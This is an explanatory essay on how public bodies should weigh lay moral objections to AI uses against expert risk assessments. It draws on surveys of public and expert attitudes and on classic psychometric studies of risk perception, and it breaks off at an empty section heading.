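# How much weight public moral intuitions should get against expert assessments of AI risk

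## Two kinds of judgement and three kinds of objection

Before an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes into use, a body such as a hospital board, a city council, a regulator or a company's management usually has to approve it. That body tends to hear two kinds of opinion. Specialists estimate what could go wrong, and they may conclude that the system is acceptably safe. Members of the public may answer that the use is wrong, and some will hold that view however good the safety figures are. Unease about AI is common enough to make this a regular problem. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults in a September 2026 poll thought the technology was developing too quickly. To decide whether to approve the system, the body needs some view of how much each opinion should count.

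### The two judgements

A *lay moral intuition* is a judgement of right or wrong that people without special training make quickly and without explicit reasoning. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), illustrates the idea with a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people say at once that the siblings did wrong, and only then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest emotional damage, though the story rules that out too. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

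*Moral revulsion* is a strongly negative intuition of this kind, felt as disgust, horror or outrage. Public opposition to AI also comes from people who have thought about the matter for years, and a petition carries their signatures alongside those of people who reacted instinctively to a picture.

An *expert risk assessment* is a specialist's estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the same two ingredients, probability and severity, in the text that the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out. Risk analysts commonly go one step further and multiply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered the field with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The product is the *expected harm*:

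expected harm = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Suppose a city wants an AI system to sort emergency calls by urgency. (The figures are invented.) Specialists estimate that the system has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious failure each year and that such a failure would kill ten people. The expected harm is 1/500 × 10 = 0.02 deaths a year. The human dispatchers who do the job now have a 1 in 50 chance of a serious failure each year, which would kill two people, so their expected harm is 1/50 × 2 = 0.04 deaths a year. On these figures, the AI system would halve the expected deaths. If a system could fail in several ways, the analyst multiplies the probability of each failure by the deaths it would cause and adds the results.

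### Three ways to object to machine-made art

Public bodies keep drawing criticism for using AI-generated images, though nobody expects the images to kill anyone. In July 2026, local artists attacked North Yorkshire Council over AI-generated images in the artwork for a trail of giant deckchairs (Eichler, 2026, *AI row erupts over Scarborough's 400th birthday deckchairs*). A month earlier, Atlanta's city council had passed a resolution to restrain the city's use of AI in public communications, prompted by a run of bizarre images on the city's social media pages (Abusaid, 2026, *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence*). CBS News' *AI-generated mural at New Jersey high school draws criticism from some students* covers a school mural that students attributed to generative AI.

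People in these disputes make several different points, often at once. One example is the statement by the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) about "Tilly Norwood", an AI-generated "actor" reportedly seeking an agent. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* quotes the union's complaint that the character's makers were using stolen performances to put actors out of work. The union also said that creativity "is, and should remain, human-centered" and that audiences "aren't interested" in watching such material.

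The complaint about lost work is a *harm objection*, a claim that a use of AI will harm someone. Evidence can confirm or refute such a claim. Artists and writers often make this objection. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the psychologist Ionela Bara cites a survey in which more than half of the British novelists thought that AI could end their careers. Sales figures will show in a few years whether they were right.

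"Creativity should remain human-centered" is a *principle objection*, the claim that a use of AI is wrong even if it injures nobody. One test for a principle objection is whether someone would still object if every artist whose work went into the training data had agreed and been paid, and no illustrator had lost a commission. Someone who would still object shows *consequence insensitivity*, which means keeping an objection even on the supposition that the use is safe and beneficial. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about suppositions like this. Only a minority opposed any given use outright (6% to 44%, depending on the use and the sample), but most of those opponents said that the consequences would not change their minds.

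The union's remark about audiences reports a *preference objection*, a dislike that makes no claim about harm or wrong. Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 Americans to name a favourite work of art and then to imagine that AI had made all of it. Some 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% would like it more. A person can like a film less on learning where it came from without thinking that anybody did wrong. (Some respondents plainly did think so, and called AI art manipulative. The sample was also small and came from a website that pays people to take surveys.)

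An experiment that Bara describes suggests that the distinction between taste and moral judgement is real. Her team showed people AI-generated landscapes and portraits in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants also read a short text on how image generators learn from existing pictures and their captions. Those readers judged the images less morally acceptable, especially when somebody stood to gain money or acclaim from them, but found them just as attractive. A separate speed test on people who had not read the text found no strong automatic tendency to link AI art with "bad" or human art with "good". Some moral resistance to AI art therefore seems to begin when people learn how image generators work, rather than as a gut reaction. Each of the three experiments had only 100 participants, so this evidence is limited.

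Public disapproval of AI may not be entirely about harm. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans judge samples from a list of 100 uses of AI. Participants ticked which of five qualities each use had (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then rated how acceptable it was. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. The same people supplied both sets of answers, which probably inflates these figures, and a much stricter version of the five-quality test explained 46.6%. Still, people can see a use as safe and beneficial but find it unacceptable because it seems dishonest or unnatural.

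Objections also change from one kind to another over time. *Moralization* occurs when people come to treat a matter of taste or prudence as a matter of right and wrong. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht thinks this has happened to attitudes to AI, as he writes in his preface to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*.

### What each objection should count for

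A harm objection is evidence about the world, so the right response is to check it. If a council wants AI-generated deckchair designs and would otherwise have paid a local illustrator, the harm is real and roughly the size of the fee. If the council had no budget for an artist, the objection fails for this project, though a broader worry about the trade may remain. What the objectors know matters more than how many of them there are, so one illustrator who can show three cancelled commissions gives the council better evidence than a thousand people who read the same post.

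No such check will settle a principle objection, because it is a moral claim that people have to argue about. The Prindle Institute (2025), for instance, answers the charge that AI art lacks human creativity by calling the software a tool, like a camera or a chisel, which makes nothing until a person wants something from it. A critic can reply that a photographer controls the picture far more closely than someone who types a sentence. The degree of control also matters to many of the people Béchard and Kreiman surveyed, 42% of whom would call the user of an AI system an artist only if that person gave it significant guidance. Arguments like this do persuade people, but they often end before everyone agrees. At that point a vote may be the fairest way to decide, and the number of people on each side starts to matter in a way it did not for the harm objection, because each citizen has an equal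 claim to a say in common rules. The vote settles what the council does, but it doesn't show that the winners are right.

A preference objection reflects a burden on the people who hold it, much like the burden an ugly building places on its neighbours. Its weight should depend on how many people mind, how much they mind, and how easily they can avoid what they dislike. A visitor to Scarborough can walk past a deckchair, while a student may pass the same mural every day for four years. A large enough benefit to others can outweigh an objection of this kind.

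Confusing the three kinds of objection leads to bad responses. One possible response is disclosure, which a member of Atlanta's council wanted from the city. Labelling each AI-generated image helps people who dislike such images a fair amount, since they can skip them, but it does little for illustrators' income. Someone who thinks using AI this way is wrong in itself would see the label only as an admission of wrongdoing.

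### Two simple answers

One way to resolve the difficulty is to defer to the experts on everything. The best reason for this is that moral intuitions have a poor record as a guide to policy. Haidt, whose theory gives intuition the leading role in moral judgement, presented it as a description of how people judge, not a recommendation. He cited work by Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about worse results, some of them disastrous, in public policy and public health. In the emergency-call example, a city that rejects the machine out of revulsion has one extra death every fifty years, and the person who dies may well have had no objection to the machine.

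The opposite answer is to let the public veto whatever it finds repellent. The best argument for this is that people should consent to what affects them. A deployed system exposes people to risks and changes the place they live in, and it seems wrong to impose that on them despite their protests because a calculation favours it. Some defenders add that revulsion may be a sign that something is wrong before anyone can explain why, as the bioethicist Leon Kass argued about human cloning.

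Neither answer works. The first fails because the experts' knowledge doesn't settle the decision. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An engineer can work out where a reactor falls relative to these thresholds, but engineering can't determine where the thresholds should be. In *Risk*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998) accordingly treats the question of when it is acceptable to impose a risk on society as an ethical one.

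The formula for expected harm also contains moral choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected harms are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so the formula favours the second option, but a reasonable person might choose the first to avoid risking a catastrophe. The formula also favours giving one person a 90% chance of death (0.9 expected deaths) over giving each of a hundred people a 1% chance (1.0), which looks unfair to the one. It leaves out whether anyone agreed to the risk and who benefits. Specialists may have views on these moral questions, but they hold them as citizens rather than as experts.

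Many specialists accept the point. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and gives regulators the task of setting it through democratically legitimate processes. In a survey cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Practice has lagged behind, however, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, scored one developer zero for how it set its risk tolerance, after finding no sign that the company had asked the public what risk they would accept.

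The veto fails for a different reason. If every citizen holds one, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive through town, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as "a society of stalemates". A majority veto avoids the stalemate, but the majority cannot tell from its revulsion alone whether the call-sorting system fails one year in 500 or one year in five, so someone has to test it. A public that blocks the system because it feels dangerous is guessing at a probability, and outrage doesn't make the guess more accurate.

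Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes an obvious compromise in which citizens deliberate about values and how much risk to bear, while specialists diagnose technical incidents. This seems broadly right, but the two tasks are harder to separate than they sound, because whoever measures severity has to choose whether to count only deaths or also lost income, or the humiliation of a caller who pleads with a machine. The split also helps only if a council knows which kind of objection it faces. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the people with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. A council that takes such complaints at face value may commission a safety study to satisfy people who would object even to a perfectly safe system.

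## Finding out what people object to and why

A council can avoid commissioning the wrong study if it first finds out what its residents object to. Petitions and public meetings are a poor guide because they only reach people who sign or turn up. Surveys can do better, but many ask about AI in general, and someone who dislikes AI in general may not object to the system the council is considering. It makes sense to move from broad questions to specific ones, asking how worried people are, then where they disagree with specialists, what they dislike about a particular use, and whether they would still object if the harm they fear never happened.

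### How worried people are

The September 2026 poll that Labow reported has a better sample than most. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel that it recruits by random selection. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting American workers.

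A politician can learn from this that the worry is widespread and crosses party lines. A hospital board deciding whether to buy a system that sorts emergency patients learns much less. "Human control" could mean a doctor who signs off on every decision, or laws to stop a powerful system from escaping its makers. A person can also think the industry is moving too fast and still want the hospital to have the system right away. And people could call human control very important without giving up anything else, because promoting innovation was on the same list of priorities and nobody had to choose between the two.

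### Where the public and specialists disagree

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons of public and expert views on AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). They asked 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) and 119 academic AI researchers about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of these, picked at random, for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026.

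The table gives the scores for a few scenarios. Scores run from −100 to +100, and a positive risk score means people saw the scenario as risky.

| Within ten years, AI … | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 50 | 4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 5 | 21 | 61 | 16 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 39 | −15 |
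| administers justice | 40 | 65 | −12 | −43 |
| creates valuable art that people trade | −24 | −11 | 3 | −16 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 62 | 46 | −51 | −22 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 | −59 | −33 |
| *average of all 71 scenarios* | 19 | 35 | −4 | −20 |

On average, the public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, though the experts' average verdict was also slightly negative. The experts were more alarmed than the public about surveillance and discrimination. The two groups ranked the scenarios in much the same order (the correlation between their value scores was 0.86), so they differed mostly in how favorably they rated the scenarios overall. The scenarios likely to cause trouble for a hospital board are those that one group rated positively and the other negatively. Both groups welcomed AI that makes diagnoses, but only the experts welcomed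 AI that decides on treatment.

In the row on art, the public gave a negative risk score, meaning that they thought it fairly safe, but still disliked it. Their objection may be one of principle or preference, but it could also be about harm to others, because the question asked about risk "for yourself personally". A respondent who worried about illustrators losing work would have had no reason to call the scenario risky. The team also asked about risk to society but left those answers out of the analysis because they were so closely correlated with the personal ones.

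Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to people's overall judgments, but the result depended on the method. When they compared people, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public, which suggests that experts give less weight even to the risks they do see. Risk had almost exactly the same weight in both groups when the team compared scenarios instead. The finding that experts see less risk in the first place is more reliable.

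For the expert sample, the team invited about 450 researchers, partly from its own network, and 119 gave usable answers. Eleven of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The experts' median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public, and about 78% of them were men, while the public sample had slightly more women than men. Age and sex may affect how people feel about AI regardless of what they know about it, and comparing averages doesn't separate those effects from the effect of expertise. Each expert saw only 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one, and the individual expert scores in the table could easily be 20 points off.

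For the Pew Research Center's 2025 report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues used much larger samples, comparing more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. The gap was about as wide on work, where 73% of experts but only 23% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Both groups were sceptical about AI in news and elections.

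Both sides could be right on the personal question, though people quote these numbers as if one side must be mistaken. People who publish papers on AI tend to make their living from it, and the same technology can be good for them and bad for a call-centre worker.

Self-interest may also explain some of the disagreement between AI practitioners and the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, and found that 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may gain from looser rules, through higher pay or faster research. The public was also more likely to believe strongly that AI cannot be creative (74%, against 32% of practitioners) and to see its present effect on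 society as negative (83%, against 46%). A safety assessment would not settle the copyright dispute, because the two groups disagree about what companies owe the people whose work they use.

Loakman and Lin's percentages do not carry over to any wider population, because they used a *convenience sample*, made up of whoever was easy to reach. They found respondents through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, and over half were millennials. About 30% of the "public" worked in technology, although their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. The survey can still show that such disagreements exist and what they are about.

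Whether experts or the public are more worried also depends on whom the researchers call an expert. In Imagining the Digital Future's *comparing general public views with expert opinions*, the technology experts were more worried than the public about privacy (79% expected a mostly negative effect, against 66% of the public), elections (67% against 51%) and especially wealth inequality (70% against 37%). The public was more worried about jobs. So a board that hears "the experts are relaxed about this" should ask which experts, and about which harm. No opinion survey can settle whether those experts deserve to be believed. Several of these surveys are also a year or two old, which is a long time in AI.

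### What puts people off a particular use

The board can't tell from any of this why people dislike a given system. To find out, Eriksson and colleagues asked Americans to tick which of five qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) each use of AI had. In a pilot study, 120 people had judged 88 uses against twelve possible moral considerations, and the team kept the five that best predicted the verdicts.

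In the main study, each participant judged 12 of the 100 uses, so about 70 people rated each one. Acceptability ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as the neutral point. Participants gave the lowest ratings to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons (1.31) or conventional weapons (1.34). The next lowest were a robot that delivers babies (1.75), physically merging a pet with AI to boost its intelligence (1.77) and criminal sentencing without human review (1.85). The most acceptable item was thanking an AI assistant (6.01). Participants were also fairly comfortable with using AI to discover drugs (4.89) and with an organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24).

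Risk alone does not explain this order. Participants rated letting AI manage one's personal finances slightly acceptable (4.25), although 79% thought it risky. A romance with a robot scored 1.89. Only 42% thought it risky, but 97% called it unnatural. Using AI to make an online dating profile more attractive scored 3.23. Only 19% thought it risky, but 84% called it dishonest.

To measure how much each quality mattered, the team used a *regression*, which finds the equation that best predicts one quantity from several others:

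acceptability = *a* + *b*₁ × risk + *b*₂ × benefit + *b*₃ × dishonesty + *b*₄ × unnaturalness + *b*₅ × reduced accountability

Here "risk" is the share of people who ticked "risky", and so on for the rest. For uses by organisations, *a* came out as 5.92 and the five weights as −1.64, +1.05, −2.27, −2.62 and −0.99. Take AI that sorts patients by urgency in a hospital emergency department. Of the people who judged it, 68% called it risky, 39% beneficial, 11% dishonest and 38% unnatural, and 46% thought that it reduced accountability. The equation gives

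5.92 − 1.12 + 0.41 − 0.25 − 1.00 − 0.46 = 3.50

which is a little on the unacceptable side. The real average was 3.75. In this calculation unnaturalness costs the system almost as much as risk does. If the equation describes what really moves people (a single survey can't prove that it does), a hospital that persuaded everyone of the system's safety would still face a good part of the resistance.

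An equation with several adjustable numbers can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the team used *cross-validation*. They left out one use, fitted the equation to the other 99, predicted the missing one, and repeated this for all 100. The 91.4% that the five qualities explained measures how accurate these predictions were. It is 22 points higher than the figure for risk and benefit alone, which is the best evidence so far that a council that asks only about risks and benefits will misjudge which uses its residents will accept.

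The 91.4% needs some care, however, because it describes average ratings, which are much easier to predict than individual ones. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. Another problem is that somebody who hates an idea may tick "risky" and "dishonest" simply to say so, in which case the ticks are a second measurement of the dislike and can't explain it. To deal with this, the team split the people who had judged each use into those who accepted it and those who did not. They worked out how often each group ticked each quality and averaged the two rates, so that an unpopular use could not look risky merely because it had more critics. This is the stricter test that brought the figure down to 46.6%. It is probably too strict, because a use may have many critics precisely *because* it is dishonest, and the group accepting the least popular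 uses must have been tiny. The true figure is likely to be between the two.

The same split suggests that people disagree mainly about benefit. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66). They agreed somewhat less about which were dishonest (0.59) or unnatural (0.55), and hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). A council that wants to narrow a dispute might therefore do better to show who gains from the system than to publish another safety report.

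The tick-boxes don't record what people mean by "risky". Some may be thinking of how often the system will fail, and others of *dread risk*, the group of features (catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal) that best predicts how risky lay people say a technology is.

### Whether evidence could change the objection

A person who ticks "unnatural" might still give way if the system saved enough lives. To find out, researchers borrow a method from work on *protected values*, the name that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca gave in 1997 to values that people refuse to trade against anything else. Three of the tests have made their way into research on technology. Applied to AI companions, they would go roughly like this:

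- **Consequence insensitivity**: should we prohibit AI companions however great the benefits and however small the risks?
- **Quantity insensitivity**: is it just as wrong to allow a few of them as to allow a great many?
- **Universalism**: would they be wrong even in a country where everyone thought them fine?

Someone who says yes to all three seems to object on principle. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin asked Americans similar questions in a 2016 study of genetically modified food. Of those surveyed, 64% opposed it, and 71% of those opponents (45% of the whole sample) wanted it banned regardless of the risks and benefits.

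*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which Inbar also worked on, applies the same approach to AI. In its latest version, most of those who opposed a use passed all three kinds of test. But AI has fewer outright opponents than GM food did in the 2016 survey. If just over half of AI's opponents object on principle, those who do make up only about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. An early version of the study covered four uses, and most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of them (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI) but not for the fourth, so a board can't assume that opponents of its own system will disregard them too.

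The researchers also tested whether people have separate objections to separate uses of AI. Of the statistical models they compared, the one that best fitted the answers had a single *latent factor*, an underlying attitude that isn't measured directly but would explain why people who condemn AI art also tend to condemn AI lawyers. They take this as a sign that a general moral feeling comes before the specific complaints. That may be so, but a single factor shows only that the answers are correlated. A general distrust of technology companies could produce the same pattern, and many people would consider that distrust a reasonable response to evidence.

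People don't always act on the principles they state, so it matters whether these participants did. The team went back to some of them 75 days after the original survey, and to others after 573 days, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) by which they had moralized it more. If a typical participant used AI ten times, one who moralized it one standard deviation more would use it about six times. People were evidently willing to give up some advantage because of their objection, and the objection lasted. The result does not rule out practical motives, because a participant who thought AI grades badly would also have avoided it.

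The most serious doubt about these tests is whether respondents accept what they are asked to suppose. Imagine a nurse who is asked whether she would still ban the patient-sorting system if it were perfectly safe. She has sat through several launches of software that the vendor called perfectly safe, and she says yes because she doesn't believe anyone could ever promise that. The researchers would record her objection as one of principle, insensitive to consequences. In fact she cares only about consequences, and a few years of honest safety data might win her over.

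Nobody seems to have measured how common such people are in the case of AI. The quantity test should screen out some of them, since a person who worries about injuries ought to think that a thousand systems are worse than one. The universalism test should screen out fewer, because someone who believes a machine is dangerous will probably believe it is dangerous in every country. Absolute answers also tend to be less firm than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who had declared a value beyond all trade-offs often backed down when asked to think of counterexamples. It seems safest to treat the share who pass the tests as an upper limit on the share who object on principle. A council running its own survey could also ask people directly whether they believe the supposition, and could replace "suppose it were safe" with a concrete case, such as a neighbouring city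 that has used the system for five years and has seen fewer deaths.

Another approach is to let people explain their views in writing and then sort their answers. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) labelled participants' answers as either cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, or rule-based reasoning, which treats some actions as right or wrong in themselves. This avoids asking people to suppose that AI is safe, but people with moral objections to AI usually defend them in practical language. Coders who go by the wording will therefore tend to undercount objections of principle, while the "suppose it were safe" question will tend to overcount them, so a council that uses both methods at least gets a range.

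### How the answers can mislead

Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change how much concern people report. Communications of the ACM describes a Pew survey of 11,004 American adults in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. A campaigner or a vendor could accurately quote only the figure that suits their case.

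Wording can also determine what kind of objection a survey finds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by agreement with three statements, including one that using such weapons is morally unacceptable. But a respondent might agree because he expects the weapons to kill civilians by mistake, and would change his mind if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The researchers accept that their questions are less suited to detecting this sort of scepticism, which would take questions that vary the weapons' expected performance or the harm to civilians.

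Survey answers can also reflect the *halo effect*, in which a general liking or dislike affects the answers to every specific question. It probably affected the German survey. Among the public, people who rated AI as riskier also rated it as much less useful (a correlation of −0.64), although many things, such as cars, are both risky and useful. The link was weaker among the experts (−0.30). A council that asks the same residents whether a system is risky and whether they approve of it can't tell which answer influenced the other. A simple remedy is to ask each question of a different random half of the sample.

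A random sample also guards against mistaking a loud minority for the public. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that headlines in a large collection of American news from 2018 to 2024 moralized AI about as much as vaccines and GM organisms, even though few of the people surveyed opposed AI outright. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht also insists that the moralizers are a minority, however loud they are and however much the media cover them. Someone who judged public opinion by the newspapers would overestimate the opposition. But a random sample can include too few of the people a decision affects most. A sample of a thousand residents may contain two illustrators, whose views would barely change the average, so if the council's decision falls mainly on illustrators, they need a separate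 survey.

Finally, opinions may change as people use the technology. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more of its uses (a correlation of 0.22), and that the uses people had encountered most often were also the most accepted (about 0.7). These correlations don't establish that objections will fade once a system is running, though a vendor will probably claim they do. At least three explanations fit the pattern, and they have very different implications for how much the original objection should count.

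People may have *learned* something. They feared that the system would make mistakes, then watched it work and stopped worrying. In that case, their objection was a harm objection, and it was wrong. Or they may have become *habituated*, as people do to a noisy road, in which case their acceptance isn't evidence that the objection was mistaken. Or there may be *self-selection*, where nobody changed their mind and the people who took up AI were those who already approved of it.

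Self-selection must explain part of the link between experience and acceptance, since people who had moralized AI earlier went on to use it less in the grading task. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because experience also went with acceptance for uses by organisations, such as automated customer service, which people often meet without choosing to. Even this evidence is unclear, because the questionnaire asked both about people's own experience and about how common the use was in their country, so the measure may partly reflect a sense of what is normal. More experienced people also saw more benefit and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness, and differences in the five qualities accounted for about 44% of the link. This is as consistent with a halo effect as it is with learning.

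A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a hospital could begin to by questioning the staff of two similar wards, introducing the system in one, and questioning both again six months later. The staff wouldn't have chosen the system themselves, which removes most of the self-selection. Those who used it have probably learned something if they now rate it as less risky and can say what they saw that changed their minds. If they find it just as risky, unnatural and dishonest as before but no longer mind, they have got used to it.

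## What makes people judge a technology risky

In the 1970s, psychologists began studying what people mean by "risky", when engineers and the public were arguing over nuclear power and seemed to use the word differently.

### Rating thirty hazards

Researchers usually study this with the *psychometric method*, in which people rate many hazards on many features and the researcher looks for the features that go with high ratings of risk. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people in Oregon from the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost word for word with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

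Participants in the risk group ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant "twice as risky". Another group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Finally, they rated each item's risk from 1 to 7 on nine features, such as whether people take it voluntarily, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

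Many of the nine features overlap. In 2013, for example, when participants thought science understood a risk well, they usually thought the people exposed to it did too (a correlation of 0.85). *Factor analysis* finds a few underlying scales that would account for such overlaps. Two scales captured 84% of the variation in the nine ratings. One was dread risk, which included a gut-level feeling of dread along with catastrophe, lack of control and other features. The other was unfamiliarity, which combined newness, delayed effects and poor knowledge of the risk.

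Fox-Glassman and Weber then scored each item on both scales and fitted an equation to the average risk ratings:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unfamiliarity

The equation gives a perceived risk of 35.3 for an item with average scores, and 44.0 for an otherwise average item that scores two points higher on dread. It explained about 60% of the variation in perceived risk between items.

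The minus sign means that unfamiliar items seemed safer, which is odd because people often cite this research as proof that the public fears whatever is unfamiliar. The choice of items may explain this, since the unfamiliar ones include food colouring and the familiar ones include smoking and handguns. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine features as separate predictors, newness went with higher perceived risk, but so did being easy to control. Nine overlapping predictors and only 30 items can easily produce results like that, so the finding about dread is much firmer than any about unfamiliarity.

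Comparing two radiation technologies shows what dread adds to perceived risk. The table gives average ratings from 2013, with the control and newness scales reversed so that a high number always means more of the feature named.

| | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk** | 64 | 20 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Outside personal control | 5.8 | 4.5 |
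| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| New | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Participants thought that science understood the two about equally well. The big differences are in catastrophe, dread and death.

These figures, like the acceptability ratings for uses of AI, are averages across people. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 hazards, some of them new to the list. They found the same two scales in the averages but only modest support for them in individual answers. Dread therefore explains differences in perceived risk between technologies, such as why nuclear power ranks above X-rays, better than it explains why one person is more frightened than another.

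People who rate a technology as risky don't necessarily want it restricted. In 2013, handguns had the highest perceived risk (77), but participants on average found that level acceptable. The people who rated risks gave cars only 50, yet wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. In the 1978 study, people had tended to want the riskier items made safer. Since that pattern doesn't always hold, a council should ask both how risky people think a technology is and how much safer they want it to be.

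### Deaths and disasters

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) gave the 30 items to three lay groups and to 15 people who worked in risk assessment. The lay groups were League members, college students, and members of a business and professional club called the Active Club. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the Active Club ranked it 8th and the experts 20th. League members ranked X-rays 22nd, students 17th, the Active Club 24th and the experts 7th. The psychologist Paul Slovic republished these rankings in *Perception of risk* (1987), where he also extended the method to 81 hazards and 18 features. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) wrote that surveys still found the public more worried than most radiation experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, and less worried about X-rays and radon gas.

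Lay people's risk ratings reflected more than how many people they thought each hazard kills. When League members and students estimated deaths directly, they gave nuclear power the fewest of all 30 items in an ordinary year, but they still rated it the riskiest. The researchers also found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely (a correlation of 0.92) that they seem to have taken "risk" to mean "deaths per year". For the lay groups, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62.

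When they rated nuclear power, they were thinking about a disastrous year. Asked how much worse such a year would be than an ordinary one, almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against one that bad in the next year. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, so the two sets of figures aren't quite comparable. The potential for disaster can't explain all the risk ratings, since it plays little part in most of the 30 hazards. For the League and the students, though, the researchers could predict risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the death estimates for normal and disastrous years.

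### Where lay judgement goes wrong

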